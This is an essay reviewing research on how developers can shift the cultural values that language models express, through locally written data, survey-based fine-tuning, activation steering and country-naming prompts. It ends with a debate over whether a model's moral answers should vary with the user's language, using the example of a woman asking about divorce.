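Developers can change the values a model expresses without first knowing what caused its Western skew. They can alter the training text, the post-training, the model's internal states or the prompt. Researchers have tried all of these, but many of their tests measured cultural knowledge or the detection of offensive language instead of values.

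### Text that local speakers write

Translating English training examples into Hindi adds Hindi text to a model's training data without adding Indian opinions, a limit that *The Culture Funnel* also pointed out. A translated answer about weddings still describes the kind of wedding its English-speaking author had in mind. The alternative is to have speakers of each language write their own examples.

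The Aya dataset, which Shivalika Singh, Freddie Vargus and others released in 2024, does this for post-training. It has about 204,000 instructions and answers that fluent speakers wrote or corrected in 65 languages. The same project also released a collection about 2,500 times as large, with 513 million examples in 114 languages, but most of those came from machine translation or from fitting existing datasets into templates.

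The project mainly tested how well models followed instructions in each language, so its results don't show whether training on answers by local writers moves a model's values toward those of their society. The volunteers may also not be typical of their society, since people who contribute to an AI project online are probably younger and better educated than average. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on answers to the same instructions, one on answers written by Egyptians and the other on translated answers by Americans, and then survey both copies about their values.

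### National and regional models

Some developers go further and pretrain on more text in a local language, either from scratch or starting from an existing model. In earlier tests, one such model, the Arabic-adapted AceGPT, narrowed the gap between how well it imitated Americans and how well it imitated Egyptians, mainly by getting worse at imitating Americans.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested three more models: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. They asked each model to predict how a person from a given country would answer WVS questions, and measured how much closer this brought its answers to respondents' actual answers. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance, the four general models' answers moved 0.036 to 0.121 closer to those of respondents in Egypt, Jordan and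 Morocco, while Jais's moved 0.022 further away. Airavata did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 for India but worse than the other three general models, and YandexGPT came last for Russia.

These scores compare each model with its own answers to plain English questions. A local model that already answered like an Egyptian would have little room to improve, so a low score doesn't prove that its values are less Egyptian. The local models are also small. Jais and YandexGPT each have about 8 billion parameters.

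*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, though on a single question. It asked Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to rate how important God is in life from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 kinds of people from the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the survey's latest wave has no Polish data. None of the models matched its home country best. Qwen3-4B did worst on China, where its distance from the survey data was 0.436 out of 1, the largest for any model and country. Qwen was also the smallest of the three models, so its poor score may reflect its size more than its Chinese training text.

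### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If a model's answers differ from a population's, a developer can train it on that population's answers. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) did this in *CultureLLM* with only 50 WVS questions. They used GPT-4 to reword each question several times, paired each rewording with a culture's average answer, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result for about $6 per culture. The Arabic version learned to agree strongly that men make better political leaders than women, while the English version learned to disagree.

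The fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, but nearly all the tests measured how well they could identify text that was offensive, hateful, spam or something similar. A model can get better at recognizing Arabic insults without its answers about divorce becoming any more like Jordanians' views.

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to newer models to test whether it taught them distinct cultures. They trained a separate version of each model for each of ten cultures, then tested every version on every culture's offensive-language data. If the training had worked, the Korean version should have performed best on Korean texts. For each culture, they divided the performance of its own version by that of the best version, then averaged these ratios across cultures. A score of 1 means that every culture's own version performed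 best.

In another test concerning offensive language, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 after training. Training also cut its share of invalid replies from 21% to 11%, so some of the apparent cultural learning in such studies may just be better instruction following. Adding short stories about social norms raised the score to 0.89 and helped two other models slightly. Adding Wikipedia articles along with the stories removed the gain in all three models.

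Other studies do measure survey answers. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce differences between groups' answers. Suppose 30% of rural married women without a degree in some country accept divorce, and 45% of otherwise similar women with a degree do. The training rewards the model for raising its probability of accepting divorce by the same 15 points when the description changes from no degree to a degree. A second part of the training teaches it each group's most common answer, because a model could get the difference right while both percentages were far off.

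The two-part training raised the average match with survey answers across 14 countries from 81.3 to 85.9 out of 100 when the prompt gave the country and one other characteristic. The best competing method reached 84.5. Either part of the training alone did much worse, and teaching only the most common answers left the model below its starting point. On the World Values Survey (WVS), the gap between richer and poorer countries shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1. For 11 of the countries, the test questions came from a different survey than the training data, so simple memorization is an unlikely explanation. However, another training method matched Ethiopians' answers better, scoring 85.5 against 79.3.

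Training a model to match some groups better can make it match others worse. The five groups that Bielik had matched worst on the question about God were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained it on those groups' most common answers to other questions, and the mismatch fell for all five, by 16.8% on average. Afterward, the worst-matched groups were all elderly Chinese people, as one would expect if the training had made the model give more religious answers whichever group it was answering for.

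Survey training can also reduce the disagreement within a country that a model's answers show. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means both are equally varied. It fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 on WVS answers and tested it on six new questions in 12 countries. The share of respondents whose answer the model predicted exactly rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 for Western, rich and democratic countries, and 0.11 for Nigeria.

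The most accurate model in the study treated Nigerians as almost unanimous, even though each prompt described an individual's outlook, such as strongly traditional or generally trusting, which should have helped it tell people apart. Sampling tokens more randomly did not restore the variety. Accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since always giving a question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports a trade-off between matching a culture and keeping its diversity.

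### Training on the more consistent language

Some methods need no outside data. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, start from the observation that a model may know something in Korean that it fails to recall in English. Their method, tested on Llama 3.1 8B in May 2026, works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times in English and in the local language.
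2. Measure how similar the replies are within each language, and treat the language with more similar replies as the stronger one.
3. Take the most typical reply in the stronger language and translate it into the weaker one.
4. Have the model criticize one of its own replies in the weaker language by comparing it with this translation, and train it on the result.

The team used about 5,000 such examples, plus 1,668 from the Aya dataset to keep the model from losing its general skills. They tested the model on BLEnD, which measures knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions, not values. Accuracy on English questions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. When the researchers chose the reply at random instead of by consistency, accuracy rose only to 55.9%, so selecting for consistency accounts for more than half of the gain.

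Accuracy in the local languages barely changed on average, but fell in the languages where the model was already weakest. In Amharic it dropped from 4.2% to 1.7%, and in Assamese from 16.6% to 13.4%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training examples in the smallest languages.

Using this method on values would be risky. Consistent replies are some evidence that a model knows a fact, but a consistent opinion on divorce may only show that post-training rewarded it heavily. The method would also make the model's opinions more alike across languages, which some people want but others see as the problem to be fixed.

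### Steering a model's internal states

Activation steering changes a model's answers while it runs, without retraining it. Dang and colleagues, whose June 2026 experiment found that the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map are linked inside models, used 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days that employees choose for themselves. For half of the dilemmas, the researchers recorded the model's internal state with the secular option and again with the traditional one. The average difference gives a direction, which they then added to the state while the model answered new dilemmas:

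new state = old state + strength × direction

They measured side effects by dividing the movement along the other axis by the movement along the intended one. A ratio of 0 would mean that a model could be moved along one axis without moving along the other. The ratios were 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, all models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Making a model one unit more secular therefore also moved it about three-quarters of a unit along the survival to self-expression axis.

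Some coupling between the two axes is realistic, because their correlation across countries is 0.47. But strong coupling makes it hard for a model to imitate a society such as Russia, which is fairly secular on the map yet values security more than self-expression.

Adding a detailed profile of the target country to the prompt lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama and reduced it less for the other two models. On average, the combination brought all three models closer to the surveyed positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either technique did alone. It also reduced some general ability. On a multilingual test of school and university subjects, Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 53.0% in one version of the combination, and Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.4%.

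### Naming a country

Users can tell a commercial model where they are from, even though they can't retrain or steer it. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country usually brought older GPT models' answers closer to those of its people. Wedgwood and colleagues tested four newer models on 101 WVS questions in 13 combinations of country and language, and compared different ways of mentioning the country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of local respondents, compared with asking in English without mentioning the country. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

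| Model | Local language only | "I am from" the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict how someone from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt language moved three of the four models' answers slightly away from the opinions of people who speak that language. Asking the models to predict local opinion brought their answers closest to it, except with Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. This suggests that the models have learned more about local opinion than their own answers reflect. Stating where the user is from, the only one of these prompts that resembles ordinary use, had little effect on GPT-5.4.

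In the best result, GPT-5.4's distance from local respondents fell by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because the study collected only one answer per question and prompt, and a single answer can't match a country split evenly between yes and no. One answer is also too few to measure any single question reliably, though averaging over 101 questions helps.

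Naming the country helped most on questions about religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, where people's answers differ most from the models' defaults. It helped least on questions about trust in institutions and about democracy. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, it hardly helped, and it made Qwen's predictions worse. The models seem to capture the broad contrast between religious and secular countries better than the differences among similar countries.

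### Values that change over time

A model that matches a country's values today may not match them in ten years. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, September 2026) compared estimates from Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with WVS results for 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. Each model estimated what share of a country's people would choose each answer to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map.

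When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. That is fairly accurate, since the average country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map. The least accurate placements included Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Most of these countries' languages have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole reason models misjudge a society.

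The models did much worse on change:

- **Lag.** The survey wave that best fitted a model's picture of a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.
- **Understated movement.** Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction. The models reproduced a median of only 45% to 68% of that movement, depending on the model.
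- **Missed reversals.** In six countries, including India and Japan, values had turned back toward where they came from. Of the 24 combinations of model and country, only four showed a sharp turn at the right time that covered at least half the real distance.

A model trained to match a society's answers to an old survey would keep repeating views that many people there had since given up. British acceptance of divorce, for example, has more than tripled since 1981. But Daryani and colleagues asked the models for estimates, so their study doesn't show whether the models' own default values are out of date.

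### Should the answer depend on the language?

All of these methods need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. Suppose a woman in Paris asks a chatbot, in Arabic, whether it would be wrong to divorce her husband. Whatever one thinks about values, parts of the answer should depend on her situation, such as which court can grant the divorce and whether her country of origin will recognize it. People disagree about how the chatbot should answer the moral question.

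*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. The model can present the range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), answer from a specified perspective (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a given population does (distributional pluralism).

People who want answers to fit the user's society can point out that advice has to suit the user's circumstances. A woman whose family will cut her off after a divorce faces a different decision from one whose family will help her move out, and a model with Dutch assumptions may never mention how her family might react. People who hold this view also object to a few companies spreading one view of marriage to people who had no say in it.

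But it is unclear which society the woman in Paris belongs to. Her language is spoken in some twenty countries, from Tunisia to Iraq, but she is in France and may have been born there. Wedgwood and colleagues also ask whether speaking a language implies anything about a person's values. The shifts that language causes in today's models do not help answer this. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the point a model treats as politically neutral moves with the language of the prompt, but could not detect any match between these movements and WVS values. The test covered only 16 languages, so it could have missed a weak match.

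Even if a model knew a user's country, that would be only a rough guide to her views, since country alone explained at most 28% of the differences in how well models matched individual Europeans. She may also be struggling with the majority opinion in her community. The case for fitting an answer to a society is therefore much stronger when the user asks for it, for example by asking how her parents in Amman are likely to see a divorce.

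Others want the same answer in every language, for two reasons. The first is consistency. If the woman asks again in French and gets a different verdict on the same marriage, something irrelevant has influenced at least one of the answers. The second is that some rights are universal. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives men and women equal rights in marriage and at its dissolution. People keep these rights even if most of those surveyed disagree, because rights exist partly to protect individuals from majorities.

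Neither reason fully answers her question. She can have an equal right to divorce and still wonder whether using it would be wrong. Consistency doesn't favor any particular answer, since a model that told every woman to stay with her husband would also be consistent. The uniform answer would probably be the models' current default, which is close to opinion in northern Europe. Anyone who wants models to give that answer everywhere has to defend its content as well as its uniformity.

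The third group would have the model lay out the main views and let her decide. A religious scholar, a secular friend and a family counselor might each give her different reasons, and the model can present them without guessing who she is. It can also take the same approach in Arabic and French without pressing one culture's conclusion on her.

Its weakness is that someone must decide which views are reasonable. Including a wife's duty to obey will offend some users, but leaving it out takes a side. If the woman asking has a violent husband, her question may be a request for help, and a survey of opinions is a poor response. Models may also be bad at representing the range of views in the societies where it matters most, given how little disagreement the fine-tuned Tulu 3 showed among Nigerians.

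Distributional pluralism makes more sense for simulated surveys than for advice. About 5% of Nigerians consider divorce justifiable. If a model's answers matched this distribution, chance would determine which Nigerian users got which answer: one in 20 would get the answer that divorce is justifiable, and most of the others would get the answer that it isn't.

In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise instead. They trained eight models, each on survey answers from a different country, and had pairs of them negotiate. Each model earned points for keeping to its own principles and for making proposals close to the other's position. In an ordinary debate between the American and Thai models, the outcomes drifted toward the American position, while negotiation kept them nearer the middle. This suggests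 that letting models debate their way to a shared answer can favor one culture. But a midpoint between American and Thai views may be a position nobody holds, and it would be a strange basis for advice about someone's own marriage.

Developers' published rules are closest to the third position but include parts of the other two. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should describe the significant views on contested moral questions fairly, including differences between cultures, and say plainly that serious human rights violations are wrong. These rules apply in every language. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Both documents let users ask for a particular perspective.

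Under rules like these, the woman in Paris should get a clear statement of her rights, much the same considerations in Arabic as in French, and a religious or family perspective if she asks for one. This option seems the most defensible, mainly because it depends least on guessing her values from her language. The models tested so far often fall short of this standard. For instance, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of divorce stayed close to Western opinion in nearly every language.
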